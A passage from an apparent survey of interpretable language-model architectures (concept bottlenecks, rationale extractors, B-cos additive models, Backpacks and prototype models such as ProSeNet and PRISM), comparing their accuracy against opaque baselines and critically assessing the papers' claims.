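The concepts cannot contain more information about the answer than the vector they come from, and the prediction cannot contain more than the concepts. To recover lost information, the paper adds a residual, a side path whose output is added to that of the concept part. The concept part trains on its own errors, without the residual's output, and the residual learns to correct only the errors that remain. Switching off the residual therefore restores the pure concept model. The design also aims to ensure that changing a concept shifts the full model's output by the same amount as the concept part's.

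The experiments compared four such models with an opaque one. All were tiny, with 4 to 10 million weights, and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The experiments used 623 automatically extracted concepts.

| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept on the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | More than 10 times the opaque model's | Strongest |
| Ordinary residual | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | About a third of the concepts-only effect |
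| Design based on Steerling-8B | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | Weakest |
| Isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About twice the ordinary residual's |

All four recognised the concepts accurately on new text, and adding a residual did not make them worse at it. The isolated residual kept much more of the concepts' influence than an ordinary one did.

In the paper's results, residuals close most of the gap with opaque models, but its summary claims that the models match them "without making any compromise on interpretability". With the residual switched off, the best model's perplexity rises to about the level of the concepts-only model. The part that meets all three requirements is therefore far less accurate than the full model, whose output can change even when no concept changes. The isolated-residual model also has 43% more parameters than the opaque model, so the two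 are not matched for size.

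## Classifiers that see only selected text

Concept models restrict what a classifier can use by translating the text into a list of concepts. Rationale models instead keep the original wording but discard most of the text. One network, the selector, picks a piece of the input, called the rationale, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from that piece alone. If the rationale for a restaurant review is "excellent lobster", a reader knows that the predictor did not use the review's complaint about the waiter.

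### Selector, predictor and length penalty

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained both networks together, without telling the selector which words matter. The selector gives each word *t* a probability and draws a mask *m*, where *m*(*t*) is 1 if the predictor may see the word and 0 if not. Training minimises

loss = prediction error + λ₁ · Σ *m*(*t*) + λ₂ · Σ |*m*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 1)|

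The λ₁ term is the length penalty. Without it, the selector could keep the whole text. The λ₂ term counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so it favours phrases. A four-word phrase in the middle of a text has a penalty of 4λ₁ + 2λ₂, while four scattered words have a penalty of 4λ₁ + 8λ₂.

This loss is hard to minimise because each word is either selected or not. A small change to the selector's weights usually leaves the mask unchanged, so ordinary gradient training can't tell which changes would reduce the loss. Trying every mask is impractical, since even a 20-word sentence has over a million. Lei and colleagues sampled a few masks per text and made the successful ones more probable, but this gives noisy gradient estimates. Many later models use the Gumbel-softmax method, which computes gradients from soft values between 0 and 1 and moves these towards 0 or 1 as training proceeds.

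A more basic difficulty remains, which *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) calls a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, and the predictor needs useful words to become competent.

### Early results on recurrent networks

Lei and colleagues used recurrent networks to predict ratings from beer reviews. With the full text, the mean squared error was 0.0087 on ratings scaled from 0 to 1. The rationale model, which predicted ratings from only a small share of the words, came close to this. For ratings of a beer's appearance, it selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences that people had marked as describing appearance.

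Discarding words can even help. One task was to rank similar questions from the forum AskUbuntu near the top of a list. Rationales with 11.6% of the words had a mean average precision of 54.6, against 53.0 for the full question body. The question's title scored higher still, at 60.0, so the body evidently contained a lot of distracting detail.

### BERT on the ERASER benchmark

For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In their tests, a BERT version of the 2016 design reached a macro F1 of 92.0 on film reviews, five points below a full-text model. On MultiRC, where the model judges answers to questions about a passage, it scored 64.8, within a point of the full-text model's 65.5, even though its rationales had no overlap with the evidence people had marked. DeYoung and colleagues list that run as a training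 failure.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a method that avoids joint training. FRESH first trains an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts and scores each word by the attention it receives or by its gradient (how strongly it affects the output). It keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, then trains a new BERT classifier on these excerpts alone. The table gives the macro F1, in percent, of each method's best variant.

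| Dataset | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH | Gap, FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 17 | 20% | 90 | 74 | 81 | −9 |
| AG News | 30 | 20% | 94 | 92 | 91 | −3 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 349 | 10% | 73 | 53 | 68 | −5 |
| Movies (full reviews) | 728 | 30% | 95 | 87 | 94 | −1 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 68 | 64 | 67 | −1 |

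Jain and colleagues say FRESH performs nearly as well as a classifier that reads the full text. That is fair for Movies and MultiRC but not for SST, where the selected 20% of a sentence is only three or four words. Choosing the best of four FRESH variants on each dataset also makes the method look better, since the weakest scored 68 on SST. Its main advantage is stability. Over five runs on SST, joint training scored from 47 to 84, while the best FRESH variant stayed between 80 and 82.

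Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, kept joint training but selected whole sentences and changed the length penalty so that it grows as the probability of selecting a sentence moves away from a target in either direction. With a target of 25% on MultiRC, their model kept 26% of the sentences, compared with 11% under a more conventional penalty. The scores below are weighted F1, averaged over five runs.

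| Task | Target share | Full text | Selected sentences | Selector also trained on some human rationales | Human-marked sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

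Training with human rationales for a quarter of the examples nearly closed the gap with the full-text baseline on FEVER and MultiRC. It helped little on Evidence Inference and lowered the score on BoolQ. The baseline did not get these extra labels.

The last column suggests that most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong sentences, not from having fewer of them. A predictor given only the human-marked sentences beat the full-text model on every task. But people had marked evidence for the correct answer, so their choice of sentences may have revealed some answers.

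How much text a model needs depends on the task. In *Why do you think that?*, a 2020 paper on sentence-level rationales, a model limited to one sentence per document scored 90.1 on FEVER but 53.3 on film reviews, where the spread across runs was 14.1 points.

### A closer match with full text

In the most recent and most careful comparison, Dai and Goebel trained three sizes of BERT on 20,000 IMDB film reviews, tested them on 25,000 and averaged ten runs per model. Keeping about 10% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of BERT Base from 91.4% to 91.2%. Accuracy fell more in the smaller models, from 88.9% to 88.1% for BERT Small and from 87.7% to 86.3% for BERT Mini.

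The result for BERT Base rules out a one-point loss. Even if the full-text and rationale models never misclassified the same review, the lower bound on the gap would be about −0.7 points, including variation between runs. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the rationale model contains two copies of BERT and trained for up to 35 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the baseline.

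Sentiment is an easy case because a few strong words often determine it. When Dai and Goebel applied the method to images and kept about 15% of each, their largest model lost 2.0 points on a dataset with 10 classes and 11.7 points on one with 20.

They also trained the smaller models to imitate the selections and predictions of a BERT Base rationale model. This raised BERT Small to 90.6% and BERT Mini to 89.2%, above their full-text baselines. But the baselines weren't trained to imitate a larger model, so these gains don't show that selecting text improves accuracy.

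### How a selector can encode the answer

Because the selector reads the full text, it can predict the label itself and encode it in the rationale, which is all the predictor sees. For example, it could keep the word "the" whenever a review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor would learn which label each one signals, and the pair would classify reviews accurately from rationales that explain nothing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls this "predict-select-predict".

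In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and predictor together on images of handwritten digits. They reached 96% accuracy even though the predictor received only one pixel of each image. The selector can convey the digit through the position of the pixel it chooses, even though the pixel's value does not identify the digit.

They also proved that the training objective, which penalises length to keep explanations short, favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features (pixels or words) as classes, the selector can assign a different feature to each class and reveal only the one for the correct class. This gives perfect predictions from a single feature, so the best solution under the length penalty never selects more than one.

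A selector can mislead even when its selection doesn't fully encode the prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, where a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the blood test to choose between them and then show the predictor only the scan or the X-ray, omitting the blood test even though it mattered for every patient. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the opposite problem, where the selection includes too much. If a predictor has wrongly learned that "bottle" means a positive review, a rationale that also includes real praise will hide the mistake.

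Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found signs of such failures in BERT. When they applied the 2016 design to beer aroma, 47.7% of the test reviews received a correct prediction with a rationale that contained at most 20% of the human-marked words and was at least 30% punctuation and function words. They argue that BERT's last layers make the vectors of different words too similar for the selector to tell them apart.

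Their remedy uses BERT's first seven layers to select text and the rest to predict the label. Overlap with the human rationales, measured by F1, doubled from 32.0 to 64.0, while accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 85.5%. Accuracy therefore poorly reflected the quality of the rationales. Their results include no full-text baseline, so they don't show how accuracy compares with that of a model that sees the full text.

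Dai and Goebel object to judging rationales by whether humans agree with them. If a model diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital, the hospital's name is the right rationale to show. They prefer to measure accuracy under a limit on the rationale's length, but this measure can't show whether the selected text is a code for the answer, because a successful code also raises accuracy. They acknowledge that their design remains vulnerable to such covert communication. They expect that imitating a good teacher will limit it, though a student could presumably also learn a code from its teacher.

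Jethani and colleagues offer a direct test, EVAL-X. It trains a separate predictor on random selections, in which every feature has an even chance of appearing. Because the choice of features reveals nothing about the label, the new predictor has to learn from their content. If it does much worse than the original predictor on the selector's choices, the original was probably inferring the label from which features were selected. The accuracy tables for the BERT models above don't include this control.

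Training the selector and predictor separately, as FRESH does, removes the training incentive for them to develop a shared code. But FRESH still takes its selections from a classifier that has already predicted the answer. Jain and colleagues also asked people to answer from the excerpts alone. On film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH's continuous excerpts and 84% with random ones. On MultiRC the figures were 69% and 65%, so FRESH's excerpts helped people little more than random ones did, even though using them lowered BERT's score by only one point.

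### Inference from graphs of propositions

A selector that is never trained on the task does not learn to encode the answer in its selection. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) apply this principle in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, although their classifier receives a list of simple facts instead of an excerpt. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In their example, the premise describes two girls playing soccer in a park, and the hypothesis is "The children are outdoors."

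1. A language model splits each sentence into atomic propositions, such as "The girls are in a park."
2. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, turns each proposition into triplets, such as "girl HasProperty young". It may use only 28 relations from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge.
3. A search adds facts from ConceptNet that may connect the sentences, such as "girl IsA child" and "park AtLocation outdoors".
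4. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned for the task, predicts the answer from these lists. It never sees the original sentences.

Boufouss and colleagues define the "price of interpretability" as the drop in accuracy from a text model to a graph model with the same backbone, optimiser and planned number of passes through the data. They measured it on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and on three rounds of ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool language models.

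| Test set | Text | Graphs | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6 | 89.7 | −1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4 | 56.5 | −13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2 | 46.2 | −11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | −9.0 |

The SNLI gap compares one text run with the average of three graph runs, which scored 89.2%, 89.4% and 90.4%. Two of the graph runs stopped before finishing their second pass. The paper therefore calls the gap an upper bound of roughly two points, about the size of run-to-run variation. But a single text run cannot establish an upper bound, because another might have scored higher.

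All the ANLI results are from single runs, but the gaps are much larger. With 1,000 to 1,200 examples per test set, the choice of examples could account for about six points at most.

The choice of baseline also matters on ANLI. The best graph score on round 2, 48.0%, is slightly below the published RoBERTa-large score of 48.9%, and the best on round 3, 46.3%, is above RoBERTa-large's 44.4%. Compared with that older model, reading graphs seems to reduce accuracy hardly at all.

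Boufouss and colleagues attribute the ANLI loss to the triplets, not to a lack of training data, since 600,000 extra training pairs raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on average. The 28 relations cannot distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953", and cannot properly express "taller than" or "may". Some of the loss may instead come from extraction mistakes. The model that writes the propositions fell into repetitive loops on 7% of ANLI sentences, and the clean-up may have deleted real facts.

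The lists show all the information the classifier received about the two sentences, but not how it reached its answer. In the soccer example, the answer is said to depend on the added facts that girls are children and parks are outdoors. Yet removing all ConceptNet facts left SNLI accuracy essentially unchanged, at 89.5% against 89.2%. The classifier probably learned such facts in pretraining, in which case the triplets don't show all the knowledge behind a prediction. Boufouss and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can correct wrong predictions by editing the triplets.

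## Predictions that are exact sums of word contributions

An additive model reads the whole text, whereas a rationale model predicts only from a short excerpt. The additive model's score for each class must equal the sum of contributions from each word, so a reader can see which words raised the score, which lowered it, and by how much. Some prototype models also add up contributions, but from similar training examples.

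### The sum for a five-word sentence

Logistic regression on word counts is the simplest additive text model. Each word has one fixed weight, so "good" adds the same amount to the score in "good" and in "not good". Newer additive models avoid this by letting a neural network set the weights after it has read the whole text *x*:

score = Σ *w*(*i*, *x*) · *x*(*i*)

Here *x*(*i*) is the vector for word *i*, and *w*(*i*, *x*) is a vector of weights for that word in this particular text. Their dot product is the word's contribution. The table shows invented contributions to the score for "positive review".

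| Word | "The food was not good" | "The food was good" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| food | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| was | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| not | −1.7 | |
| good | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| Sum | −1.1 | +2.2 |

The usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives the first sentence a 25% chance of being positive and the second a 90% chance.

Although both sums are exact, they can't be used to predict the score of an edited text. Subtracting the −1.7 for "not" would raise the first score to 0.6, but the model scores the sentence without "not" at 2.2, because removing the word also changes the weight on "good".

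### How B-cos layers make the sum exact

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, turned pretrained language models into additive classifiers. They started from the fact that much of an ordinary network already works by multiplication. ReLU, for example, multiplies a positive number by one and a negative number by zero. For any one input, all these multipliers are known numbers, so the network's whole computation reduces to

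*f*(*x*) = *W*(*x*) · *x* + *b*(*x*)

The first part can be divided among the words. The second part, *b*(*x*), comes from the biases, constants that each layer adds to its result, and there is no obvious way to divide it among the words. Wang and colleagues therefore removed every bias in the network. They also removed the tanh function in BERT's prediction head because it made the explanations numerically unstable. The remaining chain of multiplications reduces to a single set of weights for each text, and the contributions add up to the score.

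An exact sum can still be hard to read if irrelevant words get large contributions. To discourage this, the researchers replaced each linear layer with a B-cos transformation, which earlier work had developed for image models:

B-cos(*x*; *w*) = (*ŵ* · *x*) × |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|^(*B* − 1)

The vector *ŵ* is *w* rescaled to length one, and the cosine measures how closely its direction matches the input's. At *B* = 1 the extra factor disappears. For an input of length 2, raising *B* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.71 when the cosine is 0.9, and from 0.2 to 0.06 when the cosine is 0.1. The first output is then 27 times as large as the second, up from 9 times. To produce a large output, a layer has to learn weights that closely match the patterns useful for the task.

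Wang and colleagues copied BERT's weights into the new layers, rather than starting from random ones, to keep what BERT had learned in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the altered network on the task. *B-cosification*, a 2024 paper on image models, had already found that pretrained networks converted to B-cos networks were as interpretable as those trained from scratch, and often more accurate.

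### Accuracy against ordinary fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on AG News, IMDB and HateXplain. In HateXplain, the model classifies social-media posts as toxic or not. Each score is an average of three runs. The table uses an earlier version of the paper, and gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Backbone | Dataset | Black-box baseline | B-cos | Gap |
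|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | 95.76 | 94.81 | −0.95 |
| BERT | IMDB | 94.06 | 89.85 | −4.21 |
| BERT | HateXplain | 80.54 | 79.41 | −1.13 |
| DistilBERT | AG News | 95.59 | 94.99 | −0.60 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 94.38 | 91.30 | −3.08 |
| DistilBERT | HateXplain | 79.19 | 79.14 | −0.05 |
| RoBERTa | AG News | 95.78 | 94.88 | −0.90 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 96.51 | 91.68 | −4.83 |
| RoBERTa | HateXplain | 80.63 | 79.41 | −1.22 |

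All nine gaps are losses, averaging 1.9 points. For film reviews, the published version uses a *B* of 1.25 and reports 91.00% for BERT, which narrows the gap to −3.06 points.

Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of conventional fine-tuning. This description is reasonable for news and toxic posts but generous for film reviews, where BERT's error rate rose by about half, from 5.9% to 9.0%. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so sampling error could change this gap by half a point at most. On HateXplain, which has 1,924 test posts, the gaps are too small to interpret. Different experiments in the paper report accuracies of 78.10%, 78.64% and 79.41% for the same B-cos BERT, a spread larger than any of the three gaps.

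Wang and colleagues' B-cos BERT uses the whole film review but does no better than Dai and Goebel's BERT rationale model, which uses about a tenth of it. However, Dai and Goebel's baseline was weaker than Wang and colleagues', so the two training procedures must have differed.

It is not clear which change causes the loss. On HateXplain, removing the alignment pressure by setting *B* to 1 gave 78.07%, and restoring the biases and activation functions gave 77.65%, both below the ordinary model's 80.77%. Differences of a point are within the noise here, but there is no sign that either constraint alone is responsible.

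Insufficient retraining seems to explain part of the accuracy gap. When Wang and colleagues pretrained the altered BERT on Wikipedia for 20 passes before fine-tuning, its accuracy on IMDB rose from 89.85% to 91.75%, still 2.31 points below the baseline. This took about 37,000 training steps, five times as many as ordinary fine-tuning.

Without that extra stage, conversion takes little compute. B-cos BERT reached its best validation score on IMDB after 3,670 steps, compared with 7,330 for ordinary BERT. A pass through the IMDB data took about 10 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, and a full training run had five passes. The saving in time is proportionally smaller than the saving in steps because each B-cos layer also has to compute cosines.

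### Too much alignment

The choice of *B* matters even within its small range. On HateXplain, accuracy was 79.23% at *B* = 1.25 and 73.55% at *B* = 2.5. The higher setting shortened the explanation by concentrating it on fewer words, but this left the model with less evidence.

The constraint that produces these explanations also made the model more biased. Of the test posts containing the word "black", people had labelled 49% as toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53% as toxic, while B-cos BERT classified 57% as toxic at *B* = 1.5 and 74% at *B* = 2.5. In one example, the model wrongly classified a post as toxic, and the explanation made the bias easy to find because it assigned most of the score to the word "blacks". Replacing that word with "whites" sharply reduced the model's confidence.

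### Testing the contributions

The contributions add up exactly to the prediction by design, so the useful tests are those that show how well the contributions explain the model's behaviour. Comprehensiveness measures how many percentage points the predicted probability falls when researchers hide the words with the largest contributions. The researchers hid between 10% and 90% of the words and averaged the results. A larger fall means the contributions better identified the words the model needed.

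The table compares the B-cos contributions with the best of several methods, such as LIME, that explain a model after it is trained. The researchers applied these methods to both ordinary BERT and B-cos BERT.

| Dataset | Best other method, ordinary BERT | Best other method, B-cos BERT | B-cos contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.16 | 57.99 | 64.22 |
| IMDB | 58.29 | 70.05 | 75.33 |
| HateXplain | 44.86 | 44.93 | 59.66 |

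Wang and colleagues emphasise the average advantage of 14.63 points over the best method on ordinary BERT. But about two fifths of this advantage also appears when the other methods explain B-cos BERT, so part of the improvement comes from the network reacting more strongly to missing words. The rest comes from identifying more accurately which words matter.

They also joined two texts from different classes and checked whether the positive contributions to each class came from the text of that class. On AG News, 88% did for B-cos BERT, compared with 84% for the best method on ordinary BERT.

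The paper's claim that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful is slightly too strong. For RoBERTa, they beat all competing methods on six of nine measurements, but lost on two of the joined-text tests and on the comprehensiveness test for HateXplain. Some of the competing methods were used to explain a RoBERTa model trained with an extra penalty for unfaithful explanations.

Besides making the sum exact, converting BERT to B-cos BERT improves the explanations. On HateXplain, the same kind of sum calculated for ordinary BERT, ignoring its biases, had a comprehensiveness of 44.92, compared with 59.66 for B-cos BERT.

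For the human evaluation, five students of computing or linguistics rated explanations of 50 short texts on a scale from 1 to 5. B-cos explanations averaged 3.37 for how easy they were to understand and 3.48 for agreement with human reasoning. DecompX, the best of the other methods, averaged 2.94 and 3.16. Both differences were statistically significant, although 3.37 is closer to "moderately interpretable" than to "highly interpretable". The published study used 100 texts, and B-cos again did better. None of the texts was longer than 40 tokens, so the ratings are weak evidence about explanations of a full film review.

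### RETAIN and medical histories

Before B-cos language models, *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network with additive contributions to predict heart failure from medical records. The input resembles a text, with visits in place of sentences and codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures in place of words. The records covered 263,683 patients, with an average of 54 visits each and three codes per visit.

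RETAIN gives every code a fixed vector. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One gives each visit *j* a single weight α(*j*). The other gives it a vector β(*j*) of numbers between −1 and 1, which can shrink each number in the code vectors or flip its sign. The contribution of code *k* in visit *j* is

α(*j*) · *W*(β(*j*) ⊙ *e*(*k*))

where *e*(*k*) is the code's vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and *W* holds the weights of the output layer. Take invented values of 0.6 for α, (0.5, −0.5) for β, (0.8, 0.2) for the code's vector and (2, 1) for *W*. Multiplying β by the code's vector gives (0.4, −0.1), applying *W* gives 0.7, and α reduces this to a contribution of 0.42. The score is the sum of all such contributions plus one constant.

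The black-box baseline was a recurrent network with two hidden layers, which Choi and colleagues chose to match RETAIN's complexity and trained with the same method. They report that RETAIN was comparable in accuracy to recurrent networks and significantly more accurate than traditional models such as logistic regression.

This is a fairly well-matched comparison, but medical codes are an easier case than words. A code for high blood pressure means much the same in every record, while the meaning of a word like "good" depends far more on the words around it. The researchers had also already merged the codes into 615 groups. Rudin expected interpretable models to do well on tables with meaningful columns, and these data are close to that.

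### Backpacks and GPT-2

A language model has to score every possible next word, which requires a separate sum for each one. Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a network that produces all these sums from a fixed set of parts. Each word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, which do not depend on context. As *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) sets out the design, the model represents the text so far as

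*o* = Σ α(*j*, *s*) · *C*(*j*, *s*)

Here *C*(*j*, *s*) is sense *s* of word *j*, and α(*j*, *s*) is a weight of zero or more that a separate network computes from the context. The score of a possible next word is the dot product of *o* with that word's output vector, so the score is also a sum over senses.

Suppose "bank" has a river sense that adds 2.0 to the score for "water" and a money sense that subtracts 0.5. In a sentence about fishing, the model might weight these senses 0.8 and 0.1. The word "bank" then contributes 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.55. Since the weights cannot be negative, context can strengthen or weaken a sense's effect but never reverse it, so we can list in advance which next words each sense favours. B-cos models and RETAIN lack this guarantee.

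Hewitt and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter Backpack on web text and matched the loss, and therefore the perplexity, of an ordinary Transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The Backpack needed 37% more parameters to do this, and an ordinary Transformer with 170 million would probably have had a lower perplexity.

Wang and colleagues also converted the smallest GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, leaving the output layer unchanged. In one test, the models had to complete "Kristi gave it to" with the name "Juana", after a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango. Ordinary GPT-2 gave the right name an average of 34 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, and B-cos GPT-2 gave it 33 points more. For Llama, the margin rose from 47 to 50 points after conversion. The test is narrow, so these results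 do not show that the converted models predict ordinary text as well as the originals.

The explanations had less of an advantage here than in classification. The researchers scored each method by how highly it ranked the word that should decide the answer, with 1 for first place and 1/2 for second. Over this test and nine grammar tests, B-cos GPT-2 averaged 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the best existing method applied to ordinary GPT-2.

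### The network behind the weights

Requiring a prediction to be an exact sum of word contributions barely restricts a model if the weights can depend on the whole input. Any black box can meet this requirement. If it gives a five-word sentence a score of 3.0, a program can assign 0.6 to each word, and the contributions will add up exactly without explaining the score.

B-cos contributions are more informative than that, because they come from the multiplications the network performs. But the calculation treats the multipliers as fixed, whereas a Transformer's attention computes how much of each word's vector to pass on from the words themselves. The word "not" could change the prediction by altering the weights on "good" while its own contribution stayed near zero. A reader would then see a negative contribution from "good" but not that "not" had caused it.

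Choi and colleagues acknowledge that RETAIN leaves "a considerable portion of the prediction responsibility" to the process that generates its weights. Their formula for contributions holds those weights fixed, so it doesn't explain how they were produced. The two recurrent networks that produce them are as hard to interpret as the one they replace. De Santis and colleagues' weighted sum of concepts has the same gap, since a network recomputes its weights for every review.

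In a Backpack, what each sense of a word can contribute is fixed, but a Transformer still decides how much of each sense to use. If it gave too much weight to the river sense of "bank" in a sentence about a mortgage, the sum would show the mistake but not its cause.

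## Prototype models, from recurrent classifiers to GPT-style language models

A prototype model also adds up contributions, but each one depends on how closely the input resembles training examples. The model learns a set of prototypes, vectors that each represent a group of similar training examples, and compares every new input with them. Researchers first tried this on classifiers with a few labels. PRISM, an architecture from the company Guide Labs, extends it to GPT-style models, which must score about 50,000 possible next tokens.

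### ProSeNet

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, added a layer of prototypes to an LSTM and called the result ProSeNet. The LSTM turns a review into a vector *e*, and the layer computes its similarity to each prototype *p*(*i*):

*a*(*i*) = exp(−‖*e* − *p*(*i*)‖²)

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities. No weight can be negative, so a prototype can never lower a class's score.

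In one example, the model classifies the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". The review has a similarity of 0.69 to the prototype "good food but worst service" and 0.30 to the prototype "service is really slow". These prototypes have weights of 2.1 and 1.1 for the negative class, so together they add 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1, or 1.78, to the negative score.

A learned prototype vector does not correspond to any particular text, so Ming and colleagues replaced each prototype with the vector of the nearest training example every four passes through the training data. They also shortened the examples by deleting words that hardly affected the vector. Users therefore see the text whose vector the model uses.

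The table compares ProSeNet with the same bidirectional LSTM (which reads the sequence in both directions) without prototypes. Figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task | Black-box baseline | ProSeNet | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 95.7 | 95.5 | −0.2 |
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 61.1 | 61.0 | −0.1 |
| Proteins, 100 families | 97.4 | 97.0 | −0.4 |
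| Heartbeats, five types | 98.0 | 97.7 | −0.3 |

The Yelp scores are averages over ten random splits, each with about 21,000 test reviews. That is enough to rule out a one-point loss on the two-class task. All the reviews had 25 words or fewer, which makes it easier for one prototype to match a whole review.

Accuracy rose steeply as Ming and colleagues added prototypes, then levelled off after about 40 prototypes on Yelp and 100 on proteins. They acknowledge a trade-off, because longer lists of prototypes are harder to understand.

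The model's measure of similarity does not always match human judgment. Crowdworkers chose which of three prototypes was closest in sentiment to a given review. Their most popular choice was the model's nearest prototype in 62% of questions, while individual workers agreed with the majority 67% of the time. After the researchers updated 13 prototypes and removed 5, these figures rose to 68% and 70%, and test accuracy barely changed. Ming and colleagues call the model's improvement significant, but it amounts to only four of about 60 usable questions.

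### Prototype layers on BERT and RoBERTa

In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) put a similar layer on BERT, RoBERTa and BART, another pretrained Transformer. Accuracy on film reviews rose slightly with all five backbones they tested. On MNLI, a test of natural language inference, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.9 points with each backbone. The largest gains, up to 6.1 points, were on RTE, a much smaller dataset for the same kind of task.

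Xie and colleagues overstate this result when they say it proves there is no trade-off. They tuned their own models separately for each task but took most of the baseline scores from earlier papers, so part of the gain on RTE may come from tuning.

Their layer also needed many prototypes. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy generally rose until the layer had about 1,000, close to the 1,024 numbers in that network's text vector. Distances to enough fixed points determine a point's position, as distances to three landmarks do on a map. A layer with a thousand prototypes can therefore pass on nearly all the information in the vector, as a long list of concepts can.

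*GAProtoNet* (Wen, Tan and Weber, 2024) classifies texts using weighted averages of prototypes. Across three backbones and five datasets, its main version beat its baseline in 11 of 15 comparisons and lost the other 4, but averaged 0.1 points lower. The two largest losses, both about 1.7 points, were on Yahoo questions with ten possible topics. The paper says the model does not sacrifice accuracy, but Wen's dissertation, *Investigating intrinsic interpretability in transformer-based language models* (2026), which includes this work, claims only "competitive accuracy".

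ProSeNet scored 6 to 10 points below RoBERTa-large in the same experiments. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of prototypes, because ProSeNet was designed for recurrent networks and RoBERTa-large is a much stronger backbone.

Both newer models explain a prototype by showing the training text nearest to it, but they predict with the learned vector. If even the nearest text is far from that vector, showing it can mislead readers.

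### How PRISM scores the next token

A language model with ProSeNet's design would need a separate weight for every pair of prototype and token, or 100 million weights for 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) avoids this by giving the prototypes the same length as the Transformer's final vector *z*, so the model's ordinary output layer can score them. PRISM computes the scores in four steps.

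1. It measures the cosine similarity between *z* and each prototype, multiplies it by a learned scale and replaces negative values with zero.
2. It keeps the *k* highest values, called activations and written α(*i*), and sets the rest to zero.
3. It adds up the active prototypes in proportion to their activations, which gives an approximation of *z*: *ẑ* = Σ α(*i*) · *p*(*i*).
4. It computes the residual *r* = *z* − *ẑ*, which is whatever the prototypes missed, and adds it back before the output layer *W* scores every token.

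The score of each token is then an exact sum of prototype contributions and a remainder:

scores = Σ α(*i*) · *W p*(*i*) + *W r*

The term *W p*(*i*) is a fixed list of token scores for each prototype, so a reader can see in advance which tokens the prototype gives high scores to. In a 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM, for example, one prototype is active after phrases like "build a sense of" and gives high scores to "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

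As an example with invented numbers, let *z* be (4, 3), the scale be 1, and the output weights for the word "lake" be (1, 2). The model keeps the two most similar of three prototypes.

| Part | Vector | Cosine with *z* | Activation | Contribution to "lake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Prototype 2 | (0, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Prototype 3 | (−4, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
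| Residual | (0.8, 0.6) | | | 2.0 |
| Sum | | | | 10.0 |

An ordinary output layer applied directly to *z* gives 4 × 1 + 3 × 2, which is also 10.

### Where a loss can come from

The two results agree for any set of prototypes, because the approximation cancels out:

*W*(*ẑ* + *r*) = *W*(*ẑ* + *z* − *ẑ*) = *Wz*

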